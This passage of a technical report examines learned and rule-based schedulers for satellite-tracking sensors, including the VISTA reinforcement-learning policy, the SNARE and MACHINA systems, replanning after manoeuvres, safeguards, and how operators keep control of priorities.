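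With 5,000 objects, lengthening the shortlist from 15 to 45 cut the final uncertainty by 84%, but going beyond 60 reduced it little further. Since the policy can only choose objects on the shortlist, the formula that ranks objects for it needs as much scrutiny as the reward.

Next, the network turns the sensor, its teammates and each shortlisted object into separate lists of numbers. An object's list covers its relative position and velocity, uncertainty, size and time since last observation, among other things. A step called attention then compares all of these items with one another. From each item the network calculates a query, a key and a value, and it combines them as

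$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The better an item's key matches the sensor's query, the more its value contributes to the sensor's new description. The order of the items doesn't affect the result.

Attention covers only the current step, so its output passes through a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a summary from one step to the next. This summary can include where the sensor has been pointing and whether the catalogue is improving.

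The last step is the pointer. The memory produces a query $q$, each shortlisted object has a key $k_i$, and the object's score is

$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The network also scores the option of keeping the current pointing direction. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, so three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get 67%, 24% and 9%. Each object's score belongs to the object rather than a numbered slot, so the same network can choose among ten objects or sixty.

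All the sensors share one set of weights but keep separate memories. During training, they all receive the same reward, based on the state of the whole catalogue, which encourages them to cooperate. The network for the 12-sensor test has fewer than 100,000 weights, compared with three million in the older design that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues tested alongside it. It can choose observations for 144 sensors in one batch in 11 to 14 milliseconds, depending on the length of the shortlist.

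### The reward that led to neglect

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues first tried rewarding each step's improvement. In large scenarios the policy learned little this way, because improvements become tiny once the catalogue is in good shape. They switched to rewarding the state of the catalogue itself:

$$r=\max\!\left(1-\frac{\bar U}{U_{\text{ref}}},\ -1\right)$$

Here $\bar U$ is the average uncertainty of all objects and $U_{\text{ref}}$ is its value at the start.

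With small populations and fixed ground sensors, this reward produced policies that neglected the worst-tracked objects. The paper does not explain why, but rewarding an average can easily have this effect. For example, a sensor might have time either to make a long turn to one badly tracked object and cut its uncertainty by 20 km, or to stay where it is and cut the uncertainty of ten others by 3 km each. Staying improves the average more, because the total reduction is 30 km rather than 20 km.

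Discounting may have made this worse. In the published single-sensor settings, $\gamma$ is 0.67 per five-second step, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. That sensor turns at half a degree per second and needs a minute to turn 30°. If the neglectful policies were trained with a similar discount, rewards that required turning that far had almost no weight in training.

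The remedy was a "badness" score that combines the average, the worst-tracked tenth of the catalogue and the single worst object:

$$B=0.55\,\psi\!\left(\frac{\bar U}{0.8}\right)+0.30\,\psi\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{tail}}}{2.5}\right)+0.15\,\psi_M\!\left(\frac{U_{\max}}{3.5}\right)$$

Uncertainties are in kilometres, and $\psi$ and $\psi_M$ are increasing functions. The new reward is higher when the policy lowers $B$ and keeps it low, and it includes a bonus for high precision. With this reward, the worst object's final uncertainty was 1.9 km, compared with about 4.2 km under the information-gain rule.

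The 12-sensor policy kept the plain average in its reward and did not show the same neglect. At the end of the test, its 99th-percentile uncertainty was only about 29% above the median. A reward that works for twelve fast sensors can therefore fail for one slow sensor, so developers need to check the worst-tracked objects separately for each network.

### What VISTA achieved

The goal of the single-sensor test was to reduce the average uncertainty of 30 objects over about five and a half hours, using a ground sensor. In the larger test, 12 sensors in orbit observed 2,000 objects. The comparison rule always chose the observation with the greatest expected information gain, measured as the predicted reduction in uncertainty in kilometres.

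| Test | VISTA | Information-gain rule | Older network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sensor, 30 objects: time to reach a 1 km average | 13,245 s | 18,745 s | 19,245 s |
| 12 sensors, 2,000 objects: average after five hours | 0.085 km | 3.4 km | 12.6 km |
| 12 sensors, 5,000 objects, no retraining: average after five hours | 0.82 km | 29.9 km | 27.7 km |

The 12-sensor tests started from an average of about 17 km, so with 5,000 objects both rivals finished worse than they began.

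Leiva-Vélez and colleagues also tried networks of different sizes on catalogues of up to 20,000 objects, again without retraining. A network passed if at least 80% of its runs reached an average of 1 km within five hours. For 20,000 objects, 48 sensors passed and 42 failed. Across all catalogue sizes, passing took roughly one sensor for every 412 objects. For $N$ objects and $M$ sensors, the recovery time in hours came to about

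$$T=0.00535\,\frac{N}{M}-0.483$$

This formula predicts that the 42 sensors would recover in about two hours, yet they failed a five-hour test. The formula was fitted only to successful networks, so it can't predict the point at which a network will fail. But each network had only two, four or six runs, and with two or four, a single bad run counts as failure. Neither figure is a sound basis for deciding how many sensors to buy.

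### Unfamiliar orbits and wrong labels

The single-sensor policy performed well under some changes. With four times as many objects, or four times the initial uncertainty, its final result was still almost 90% below that of the information-gain rule.

VISTA performed less well when the orbits changed. In training, the objects had orbital inclinations (tilt relative to the equator) between 35° and 85°. When tested on inclinations in a band centred on 150°, VISTA's final uncertainty was 68.8% worse than that of the information-gain rule and slightly worse than the older network's. Few real satellites orbit at 150°, but many Earth-observation satellites orbit at about 98°, which is also outside the training range.

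Leiva-Vélez and colleagues see the failure as a sign that the policy had learned orbital geometry and not just statistics about uncertainty, and they recommend training on a wider range of orbits. Both points are reasonable, but an operator would have had no warning of the failure, because the policy returns bad choices as quickly as good ones.

A third test used two types of sensor, one better at short range and the other at long range. The policy learned to divide 240 objects sensibly between them. Swapping the type labels without changing the sensors raised the average uncertainty by 76%, from 0.46 to 0.82 km. A wrong entry in a real configuration file might have a similar effect.

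### Were the baselines strong?

The tests compared the network designs fairly, because the older network got its own search over settings and, in the single-sensor test, far more training than VISTA.

The non-learning baselines were weaker. In five hours at one choice every five seconds, 12 sensors make about 43,000 choices, or more than 20 for each of 2,000 objects. The information-gain rule still left an average uncertainty of 3.4 km, which suggests that many of those choices were wasted. Sensors may have turned towards distant objects and switched targets before they arrived. Several sensors may also have chosen the same object, since the paper mentions a measure against duplicates only for its short look-ahead search. A stronger rule would divide each gain by the slew time and forbid duplicates, both easy changes. The look-ahead search, which heavily simplified the future, did no better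 than the information-gain rule in the single-sensor test.

The paper cites optimisers that have handled thousands of objects but does not run any of them. VISTA's results are therefore good evidence that it beats simple one-step rules in this simulator, but not that it beats a well-built optimiser.

Research on Earth-observation satellites offers a better model. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared trained policies with an integer-programming solver. When requests were numerous and evenly spread, the policies took about 10 milliseconds per decision and beat the best schedule the solver found in an hour. The policies achieved about 80% of the solver's upper bound in that case, but only 68% when requests clustered around cities. A similar bound for VISTA would show how much room it leaves for improvement.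 Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suits recurring, urgent scheduling problems but is not generally superior to well-tuned optimisers. They also want comparisons to report training time, which the 10-millisecond figure excludes.

### What the simulation left out

The VISTA simulator omits much of what makes tracking difficult.

- No object manoeuvres.
- Every orbit is a perfect ellipse, without drag or other perturbations.
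- Sensors aim at an object's true position, so orbit error never makes them miss.
- The Earth does not rotate.
- There are no detection errors, and software never matches an observation to the wrong object.
- Every sensor has up-to-date catalogue data at every step, with no communication delays.
- In the 12-sensor tests, observations are equally accurate at any distance.

The lack of Earth rotation in the simulation matters particularly for the single-sensor test. Earth's rotation would carry a real site through about 83° during the run. The simulated site stayed still, and the 30 orbital planes crossed the equator within 10° of one another, so objects could pass the sensor in the same way on every revolution. At a real site, many of them would go out of view for hours after a few passes.

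Leiva-Vélez and colleagues argue that the comparison is still informative because every method was tested in the same simplified simulation. But training fits a policy to that simulation, while the information-gain rule is not fitted to it in the same way. An engineer can give the rule a better orbit model on the day of installation, whereas the policy may need retraining. The ranking could therefore change in practice, and Leiva-Vélez and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive in a more realistic simulation.

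### Onboard schedulers and real trials

A satellite that photographs other satellites has to manage its battery and data storage as well as choose targets. Huterer Prats, Schaub and Wheeler trained a policy for this job in *Reinforcement Learning for Space-to-Space Surveillance* (2025), using a detailed spacecraft simulator and 100 targets with exactly known orbits. They compared it with a simple rule that always picked the target needing the smallest turn. Both schedulers ran with a safety shield that made the satellite charge when its battery fell below 20% and send data to the ground when storage passed 99%.

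The simple rule took slightly more usable pictures than the policy, 86.9 per run against 84.5. The policy delivered slightly more to the ground, 71.1 against 69.8, but over 100 runs a difference that small could easily be chance. The policy was clearly better at keeping the satellite safe. The shield intervened 22.8 times per run with the simple rule but only 3.3 times with the policy, which had learned to send data down while its targets were in the Earth's shadow.

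There seems to be no published trial of a learned policy scheduling real satellite-tracking sensors. Of the 203 papers that Lu and colleagues reviewed, three report tests in orbit. These cover two demonstrations, neither of which involved scheduling. In one, a policy trained entirely in simulation pointed the small satellite InnoCube to within 1° per axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's usual controller did so in three out of seven. A policy trained in simulation can therefore work in space, at least for a well-understood physical task.

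The nearest operational case is NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, a science mission launched in September 2025. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) reports that a learned scheduler has been the mission's default since it began, and that its schedules score higher on science quality than those of simple rules. A full training run takes less than six hours, so the team retrains the policy when conditions change instead of trying to build one that can handle every change. A tracking network could do the same for a new sensor or a shift in priorities, but retraining would take too long to respond to a satellite that manoeuvred ten minutes ago.

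Astronomers have also let an AI scheduler choose targets for the Blanco telescope in Chile. A team member quoted in the University of Chicago's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* called its performance "comparable to a human's ability". Unlike satellites, however, stars and galaxies stay close to their catalogued positions.

A more cautious approach is to run the policy without letting it control anything. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Melville, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory project for a small satellite. A copy of the policy runs on board in an isolated environment, receives summaries of live data and predicts commands, but has no authority to issue them. A tracking network could run a policy alongside its current scheduler in the same way. Operators would see where the policy's choices differ from the scheduler's, but not what results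 the policy's choices would have produced.

### What attention plots can tell an operator

An attention plot shows how much weight the network gave to each object or sensor. In VISTA's single-sensor test, the network tended to give an object more weight the more uncertain it was and the longer it had gone unobserved. In the 12-sensor test, weight was more closely related to how far the sensor would have to turn. Such plots are a useful rough check, because weights unrelated to any sensible quantity would be a reason to investigate.

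The attention plots cannot show why the policy made a particular choice. The memory and the pointer come after attention, so the policy does not always choose the object with the most weight. In the 12-sensor test, a sensor gave its teammates 14.3% of its attention, compared with the 15.3% they would have received if every item had equal weight. This result alone does not show whether the policy makes good use of a sensor's teammates or ignores them. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues caution that these patterns do not establish cause.

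Changing an input and rerunning the policy gives a better answer, as swapping the labels did. If an operator questions a choice, the software could show the probabilities the policy assigned to the chosen object and the runner-up, then rerun the decision with, for example, the chosen object's uncertainty halved. The rerun requires a record of the policy's memory and inputs at the time of the original decision.

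### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a mask, which VISTA already has. It removes infeasible objects before the softmax step, so their probability is exactly zero. A mask is only as accurate as the predicted observation windows, and it can't stop the policy from neglecting an object, because ignoring an object is always feasible.

A fallback rule can deal with neglected objects by giving the next feasible slot to any object close to its maximum gap, whatever the policy selects. This is the tracking equivalent of the satellite's safety shield. The software should count these interventions, because a rising number is an early sign that the policy no longer suits the conditions. As a different kind of fallback, Heimdall runs several algorithms in parallel, including the learned one, and carries out the plan with the best score. A poor plan from the network does no harm as long as another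 algorithm produces a better one, but a fault in the scoring formula affects the final choice whichever algorithms are running.

A first step in detecting unfamiliar conditions can be to compare the current catalogue with the training data. Checking the range of inclinations would have flagged VISTA's worst failure before the policy chose any observations. The network's internal states may also help. When Leiva-Vélez and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, the states from the unfamiliar inclinations formed a separate branch. They used the plot to interpret the failure, so an automatic alarm based on these states would still need testing.

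An operator can also run the policy and a simple rule forward in the simulator from the current catalogue, and switch to the rule if it performs better. This check would have caught the inclination failure too, since the information-gain rule did better in the same simulator. It cannot detect faults in the simulator itself. If real satellites manoeuvre and simulated ones do not, the operator can measure the resulting loss in performance only from actual observations.

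## Replanning when priorities or events change

A schedule starts going out of date as soon as the scheduler issues it. Mission Delta 2, the Space Force unit that includes the 18th Space Defense Squadron, processed more than 120 launches and at least 474 re-entries in about six months, according to Ayre. That is more than three events a day, not counting manoeuvres, which are far more common. In 2024, Gagnon quoted a figure of 11,000 manoeuvre warnings a month, or about one every four minutes. Sensors cannot follow up all of these events, so someone has to decide which ones justify changing the plan and how much of it to change.

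### Triggers and how a network detects them

| Trigger | How the network can find out |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | The object appears away from its predicted position, or does not appear at all |
| Launch | Advance notice, or infrared satellites that detect the rocket's exhaust |
| Break-up | Many uncorrelated tracks appear near a known object's orbit |
| Re-entry | Successive orbit updates show the object descending quickly |
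| Missed observation | The sensor reports a failure, or no data arrive by the deadline |
| Sensor outage | Status messages stop, or the flow of data drops |
| Cloud | Forecasts, a camera at the site, or missing stars in the images |
| New order | A message from someone entitled to change the priorities |

The slow way to detect a manoeuvre is to collect enough observations to fit a new orbit and compare it with the old one. Joint Commercial Operations wanted earlier alerts, based on the residuals, which are the differences between measured and predicted positions. For a telescope, which measures two angles, a simple test uses the squared Mahalanobis distance

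$$d^2=r^{T}S^{-1}r$$

where $r$ is the residual and $S$ is the covariance that the software expects for it. The software raises an alert if $d^2$ exceeds a threshold $c$. If the satellite has not manoeuvred and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a false alert is $e^{-c/2}$.

A threshold of 9.2 gives each test a 1% chance of a false alert, so a network that tests 400 satellites a night will get about four. Raising the threshold to 13.8 cuts this to one every two or three nights, but a satellite then has to be about 22% further from its predicted position to trigger an alert. The improvement is usually smaller in practice, because real errors include more outliers than a bell curve predicts. During a geomagnetic storm, extra drag can also push many low-orbit satellites over a threshold set in quiet conditions.

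Missed observations are harder to interpret because the cause may be cloud, a broken sensor, or a manoeuvre large enough to take the satellite out of the field of view. Joint Commercial Operations wanted an alert only when neither weather nor visibility explained the miss. This needs one program with access to the forecasts, the observation windows and the state of each sensor, because otherwise a single failed telescope can be mistaken for manoeuvres by many satellites.

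For announced launches, the cell prepared expected trajectories in advance and rotated them if the rocket left late. It could not detect unannounced launches on its own. Responding too quickly can also cause errors, because an orbit estimated while the engine is still firing will be wrong by the time the engine stops.

To handle uncorrelated tracks, the cell was integrating Dungeons and Dragons, a program from the TAP Lab, a Space Force software laboratory. The program combines tracks into candidate orbits and traces them back in time to look for an origin. If it finds no origin, it uses a set of criteria to judge whether the object could be a threat. In June 2025, its alerts did not yet trigger follow-up observations automatically.

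### Four ways to respond

Waiting for the next planning cycle takes the least effort and is fine for a minor change in priorities, but after a manoeuvre the delay can make the satellite much harder to find. When Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred in September 2026, it was about a minute late after one revolution and nearly 15 minutes late after a day. A sensor looking for it soon after the manoeuvre would have had to search a much smaller area of sky and span of time than one following the next day's plan.

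The scheduler can also repair part of the schedule. It puts the urgent observation in its best window, removes whatever conflicts with it, and tries to fit the displaced observations in later. The repair has almost no effect on the observations collected if the displaced object is still visible in an idle slot an hour later, but the network loses that observation if the object has set. Joint Commercial Operations asked for roughly this, with routine tasks reallocated so that urgent ones disturbed the baseline plan as little as possible.

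The scheduler can also solve the whole problem again from the current state. Carden and colleagues object that a schedule is optimal only if all of it is carried out, and each new solution replaces the plan that the earlier observations were part of. That is true, but the new plan can still make the best use of the remaining hours, and no method can do more by then. Their other objection, the amount of computation required, has weakened since 2021 because programs such as Heimdall are so fast. The larger problem today is probably instability, because a small change in the inputs can produce a very different schedule with almost the same score.

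A sensor network can also work without a detailed schedule, with each sensor choosing its next object when the sensor is free. MITRE's SNARE works this way.

### How SNARE chooses

In SNARE, the value of having sensor $i$ observe object $k$ at time $t$ is

$$U_{ik}(t)=L\big(v_{ik}(t),\;r_k(t),\;\hat r_k,\;o_k(t),\;\hat o_k\big)$$

The first input, $v_{ik}$, indicates whether the sensor can reasonably observe the object now. The time since the object's last validated track is $r_k$, and $\hat r_k$ is the longest intended gap. The number of validated tracks in the past 24 hours is $o_k$, and $\hat o_k$ is the intended minimum. The function $L$ turns these into a value between 0 and 1.

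Carden and colleagues do not publish the formula for $L$. A simple invented version for visible objects shows how such a ranking behaves:

$$L=\tfrac12\min\!\left(1,\frac{r}{\hat r}\right)+\tfrac12\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{o}{\hat o}\right)$$

| Object | Time since last track | Longest intended gap | Tracks in 24 hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 18 hours | 24 hours | 1 of 2 | 0.63 |
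| Satellite, routine | 1 hour | 2 hours | 6 of 8 | 0.38 |
| Same satellite, suspected manoeuvre | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 6 of 20 | 0.85 |

On a routine night, a sensor that can see both a satellite and a piece of debris would observe the debris. If the software detects a possible manoeuvre by the satellite, it tightens the satellite's tracking requirements, which raises the satellite above the debris in priority. Every sensor uses the same formula and data, so nobody has to order the change.

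The full cycle runs as follows:

1. A computer attached to the sensor ranks the objects that the sensor could observe now.
2. The sensor takes the highest object on the list that it can actually observe, allowing for local conditions.
3. Other computers, called validating nodes, check that the choice is feasible and does not duplicate another sensor's work.
4. The sensor makes the observation, and the validating nodes compare it with the catalogue. If they cannot identify the object, they create a temporary entry, usually with strict requirements so that more observations follow.
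5. For a known object, they update the orbit and calculate how early or late it arrived. A suspicious result raises its value sharply until the network has custody again.
6. Every sensor's computer receives the update, and the ranking changes.

Operators can also use the average value across the catalogue as a rough measure of workload. The average approaches 0 when the network has spare capacity and 1 when the network is overloaded, although a change in the requirements will also change it.

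Like other greedy rules, SNARE takes no account of how soon an object will set.

Lost objects could cause a worse problem, because in the scheme as described only a validated track reduces an object's value. If a satellite has moved out of the field of view, it stays at the top of the list after a failed attempt, and sensors may keep returning to the same empty patch of sky. A working version would need to lower the value temporarily after a failure or start a search. The Purple Mountain Observatory's scheduler, as Yuan and Lin describe it, searches by laying a grid of points around the predicted position and observing the most promising region. It also adds a search automatically when a priority object has gone unobserved for longer than a set time.

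Self-tasking also depends on shared data. Carden and colleagues want each sensor to keep working if it loses its connection and to merge its data later. But until it reconnects, it will not receive the other sensors' results, so it may repeat their observations.

### The simulation with 1,000 manoeuvres

In their own simulation, the developers gave SNARE and the SP Tasker the same sensors, catalogue and manoeuvres, and increased the number of manoeuvring objects in stages to 1,000 at once. In that last test, SNARE recovered objects six hours faster and cut violation time by 78 minutes. Its orbit estimates were 0.8 km more accurate on average, and more than 3 km more accurate for over 10% of the catalogue. It also improved the revisit interval by an average of 173 minutes across 99% of the catalogue.

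In the original paper, the six hours are a saving in recovery time, which starts only when a sensor observes the object again after it manoeuvres. Breaking Defense's *Revolutionary Tech Could Allow Near-Real Time Space Tracking, MITRE Says* and MITRE (2024) both make the figure sound broader by describing it as time saved in re-finding the object. Carden and colleagues measured the delay before that observation separately, as "reacquire time", but gave no result for it. That delay may matter more to a team that issues warnings, because until it ends nobody knows that the satellite has moved.

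The comparison could also be unfair to either system. If the simulation left out the changes that operators make by hand to the SP Tasker's plan, SNARE's real advantage would be smaller. But the developers had switched off tip and cue, one of SNARE's main features, in their first experiment. If it was still off in the larger test, SNARE might do better in service.

A $300 mini-computer ran SNARE on a telescope at MITRE's observatory, and the team then connected three sensors. In July 2021, MITRE gave the software to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, which began work on an operational prototype. Carden told Breaking Defense that the government still had to choose an architecture and work out how to connect SNARE to existing systems without disrupting them.

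In a reply to a July 2022 State Department request, released later, MITRE still described SNARE as "in prototype" and as a "candidate replacement" for the daily routine. There seems to be no public record of SNARE scheduling the Space Surveillance Network, though the Space Force may have reused parts of it in other software. The test results alone are not evidence that the scheme works in service.

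### Tip and cue

Tip and cue means using one sensor's detection (the tip) to direct, or cue, another sensor to the same object. For example, a radar might detect a satellite arriving 20 seconds early. Software then estimates where the satellite will be next, finds a telescope that can see that region, and sends the telescope a collect request. Joint Commercial Operations wanted to automate this for launches, re-entries and manoeuvres by high-priority satellites, preferably with sensors of different types at different sites.

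A second site usually helps because observing the object from another direction gives a better estimate of its distance. The cue still has to be accurate enough for that site to find the object. The first orbit estimates for a new object are rarely that good, as the simulated launch by Harris and colleagues showed, so the sensor that found it may need to observe it again first. After a small manoeuvre, the old orbit is still useful, so a distant sensor has a better chance of finding the object.

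A cue should therefore include its uncertainty and an expiry time. Joint Commercial Operations asked for a display of how the error in a post-manoeuvre orbit would grow. Operators could then see when the error would cross a limit they had set, which would give them a deadline for the next observation.

### Practice in 2025, and progress since

Practice lagged well behind these designs in June 2025, when the cell listed its own gaps. The cell could not redirect sensors around the clock, mainly because it had not yet assembled an affordable network of taskable sensors. Staff arranged some launch observations by chat, and they could not task sensors for launches at all outside the American day shift.

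Companies were already publishing manoeuvre alerts in the Unified Data Library, but nothing brought them to an operator's attention or turned them into collect requests. Operators and suppliers handled them in a chat channel instead. Staff checked plots and dashboards by hand to find missed observations. If they found a miss three hours later, a scheduler that could replan in seconds would have saved very little time.

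MACHINA, the program the cell was integrating, can already replan as objectives and conditions change, according to Harris and colleagues. The missing parts were mostly outside MACHINA: sensors that could accept a request at any hour, and messages reporting what happened to each request. Another of the cell's documents, an undated set of requirements for companies that combine data, lists these request and response messages as "in development". Joint Commercial Operations wanted the companies to read the messages to follow the status of tasking.

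The cell's role has since changed. Breaking Defense's *Space Force reorganizing to add commercial space monitoring data analysis into operations* (2025) reports that it was becoming a provider of data and analysis to operational units, and that an official compared it to an IT office. It remains the Space Force's main buyer of commercial data, according to *DOD Has Opportunities to Improve Its Use of Commercial Data* (2026) by GAO, the US congressional auditor. None of this shows whether alerts now produce collect requests automatically, and there appears to be no public update to the list of gaps.

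Leidos, a defence contractor, has connected hundreds of sensors from dozens of providers to a platform called OC2ELOT at the TAP Lab. ISS Tracker's *Tracking the next SDA challenge*, a reprint from the April 2026 issue of SpaceNews Magazine, reports that in one experimental scenario, software redirected sensors less than two seconds after detecting a launch, without interrupting surveillance of other objects. That time covers only sending out new tasks. Before a telescope can observe the object, the telescope has to turn, the object has to rise and the sky has to be clear. The lack of interruption also suggests that the network had spare sensors, which a busier network might not have.

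The move from the laboratory to operations was unfinished in April. Many of the companies lacked clearance to work in classified systems, and some were foreign, which raised questions about how to trust and protect their data. The Space Force had moved the laboratory under Kronos, a programme to modernise its command software, partly to speed up the move to operations.

### What replanning costs

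Every urgent observation uses time already scheduled for something else. Joint Commercial Operations requires companies with low-orbit telescopes to observe objects of ranks 1 to 3 on every available pass. If a telescope spends one of those passes searching for another satellite, the network misses a required observation unless another sensor can make it.

Frequent changes make a plan worse even when the total number of observations stays the same. Telescopes may spend more time turning, and forecasts of when each object will next be observed become unreliable. A plan may also need two observations, several hours apart, to determine an object's orbit. If a later change removes the second, much of the effort spent on the first is wasted.

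False alerts can cost more than either. Suppose a telescope has a 600-minute night and each search takes 40 minutes. Five alerts arrive, and only one is real. If $n$ is the number of alerts, $p$ the share that are real, $s$ the length of a search and $T$ the length of the night, the share of the night lost to false alerts is

$$\frac{n(1-p)s}{T}=\frac{5\times0.8\times40}{600}\approx 0.27$$

So 160 minutes, or 27% of the night, go to false alerts. The real event takes another 40, which leaves 400 minutes for everything else.

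A quick check before each search would save telescope time. Suppose a five-minute look at the object's predicted position rules out three of the four false alerts. The telescope then spends 25 minutes on checks and 80 on two searches, for a total of 105 minutes instead of 200. False alerts take 60 of those minutes, or 10% of the night. However, the check also delays the response to the real alert by five minutes, and a careless check might rule that alert out.

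Some false alerts come from mistakes in matching tracks to objects. If software attributes a track to a neighbouring satellite, the neighbour may appear to have manoeuvred. If it fails to match the track to any object, sensors may be tasked to search for a supposedly new object that is already in the catalogue. Harris and colleagues therefore measure the share of tracks that MACHINA wrongly labels as uncorrelated. Improving the matching software can free as much sensor time as improving the scheduler.

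It also helps to set a stricter threshold for warnings than for extra observations, because an unnecessary warning can create work for many people, while an unnecessary observation uses a few minutes of sensor time. Joint Commercial Operations proposed a loose test, based on whether a satellite could reach a protected one, to trigger extra observations when the first satellite was likely to manoeuvre. A stricter test, which could also require an unusual manoeuvre, would trigger a warning to other command centres.

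### Limits on replanning, and their price

The simplest way to keep a schedule stable is to freeze its next few slots. Sensors can then finish what they have started without interruption, but urgent events have to wait. During a ten-minute freeze, a satellite in low orbit could cross the whole sky, whereas one in geostationary orbit would still be in view. A network could reasonably use a short freeze for sensors that watch low orbits and a longer one for the rest.

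The scheduler can also charge itself for changes. If $S_0$ is the current schedule, it looks for a new schedule $S$ that maximises

$$V(S)-c\,D(S,S_0)$$

where $V$ is the schedule's value, $D$ counts the observations that differ, and $c$ is the penalty for each. Suppose a new schedule is worth 6 points more but changes ten observations. With a penalty of 1 point, the scheduler keeps the old plan. With a penalty of half a point, it adopts the new one. A high penalty gives operators a plan they can rely on, at the price of many small improvements.

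A cap on time spent on alerts limits how much scheduled observing is lost on a night with many alerts. In the example above, a cap of 120 minutes would allow three searches. If the telescope handles alerts in order of arrival, and each is equally likely to be the real one, there is a 40% chance that the real event gets no search. Ranking the alerts by credibility would lower that risk, but only alerts that have already arrived can be ranked, so someone on shift needs the authority to lift the cap.

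The cap does not determine which routine observations are displaced, so low-priority objects may still be displaced every time. Protected minimum coverage prevents this, for example by barring an urgent task from taking the last window in which an object can be observed before it reaches its maximum gap between observations. After a break-up, however, this rule might make a sensor leave a cloud of new fragments to observe an old rocket stage. An operator who finds that unacceptable should set a longer maximum gap for emergencies in advance, because removing the protection altogether would allow low-priority objects to be neglected again.

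### Predictable reactions

Satellite operators can learn a network's fixed rules by watching how it responds. Joint Commercial Operations warns in general terms that adversaries may use concealment and deception to hide satellites or their activities. If certain behaviour always draws the same sensors for the same length of time, an operator could use that behaviour to occupy those sensors while something else happens. Caps and protected coverage limit how much sensor time one object can take. Small random changes to the timing of routine observations would make gaps harder to predict but would make the schedule slightly worse.

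Collect requests can reveal what a user is watching. Rhet Turnbull, a Leidos engineer quoted by ISS Tracker, said government users sometimes want to observe an object without anyone knowing. If they send the request to a commercial sensor, the company learns which object interests them. A network that automatically sends every alert to every available supplier will get more observations, but more people will learn what it is watching.

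## Dividing decisions between the operator and the scheduler

Twenty sensors that each take one task a minute make 1,200 choices an hour. A person who spends ten seconds on each choice can review 360. If $N$ sensors each take $r$ tasks an hour and a review lasts $t$ seconds, the number of reviewers on duty has to be at least

$$n=\frac{N\,r\,t}{3600}$$

Here the workload comes to 3.3 reviewers at a time, so the network needs four people who do nothing but review. Keeping four reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 17 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for leave and sickness. Faster scheduling requires more reviewers. The 12 simulated sensors in the VISTA tests made choices every five seconds, which would take 24 reviewers at a time.

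In ten seconds, a reviewer might notice a wrong object number or an odd choice of sensor, but could not check the orbit, the weather and what else the sensor might have observed. Approving every task by hand therefore means paying 17 people for a weak check. It makes more sense for people to make other decisions, such as setting the network's goals and limits and choosing which unusual tasks deserve a proper look.

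### From an objective to an observation in MACHINA

The US Space Force's MACHINA (Mission driven, Autonomous, Collaborative, Heterogeneous, Intelligent, Network Architecture) program is built around this idea. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how people are meant to work with it. An operator states an objective, and the software breaks it down into intents, which are specific instructions with a target and constraints. The software then uses the intents to produce collect requests and a schedule. The examples in this table are invented.

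| Step | Example | What a person can do, or wanted to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep custody of satellite A from 20:00 to 04:00, priority 2 | Set the goal, the times and the priority |
| Intent | Observe A every 30 minutes, at least 20° above the horizon | Enter the target and constraints directly |
| Collect request | Telescope 7 to observe A for 40 seconds | See which sensor has the task, and the weather there |
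| Schedule | Telescope 7 observes B at 21:12 and A at 21:14 | Preview it, adjust it, and approve it before it runs |
| Result | No detection at 21:14 | Get an alert if the observation was critical |

Most entries in the last three rows were requests from users, because MACHINA was still in beta when the team interviewed them.

Two other features affect how much control an operator has. Other software can also submit objectives and intents, so a night's schedule may include goals that nobody on shift entered. The screen should show where each objective came from. Someone can also reconfigure the scheduler's reward function. This alters every later schedule, possibly without making any single task look strange, so it should be scrutinized at least as closely as a new objective.

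### What the operators wanted

Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed people from three groups. The first group tests new MACHINA features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere. The second, a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron, watches for threats to important American and allied satellites. The third operates GEODSS, a worldwide network of military telescopes that observes high orbits. The interviewees' experience ranged from nine months to 40 years.

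The paper's text gives eight interviewees, including four from the detachment, but its table lists seven, including three from the detachment. The missing person may have taken part only in a separate group interview that the team held with four detachment members.

Three researchers attended each hour-long interview and asked interviewees about their work, its hardest parts, times they had had to improvise, and what they would want from an AI partner. At least two researchers then separately searched the notes for things that people and software would have to do together. They found 22, and the paper describes seven of them as examples.

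They sorted these by four sources of trust. Three come from a 1995 theory of trust between people, reworded for software:

- Ability: can the software do what the operator needs?
- Benevolence: do the operator and the software share a picture of the situation and work towards the same mission?
- Integrity: does it perform as the operator expects?
- Task assignment: are people willing to hand over this job at all?

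The team added task assignment because some jobs need human approval for cultural or ethical reasons, even when the software does them well. In these interviews, the job that needed approval was setting priorities. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one operator said. The reason is practical, since operators may know about a political event or a change in the commander's wishes that no one has entered into the system. Another operator wanted people to give final approval before a schedule runs.

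Operators also wanted to see what the software was doing. They asked for a preview button that would play a tentative schedule forward, because many observations failed for reasons they could not see. They wanted to know which objectives were driving the schedule, when each object was last observed, and what share of the time it had missed its revisit requirement. At the time, they had little idea what other sites were collecting. One operator suggested letting someone in Maui see Colorado's schedule, with a chat window between the two sites.

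The group interview produced a sketch of a screen with a timeline along the top. The operator can scroll back to past observations, shown in green if they succeeded and red if they failed, or forward to planned ones. Most missed observations are routine and can wait, so only those an operator has marked as critical raise an alert. The alert also shows when another sensor has taken over. Clicking on an object opens a window with the assigned site, its local time, the weather and the object's usual behaviour.

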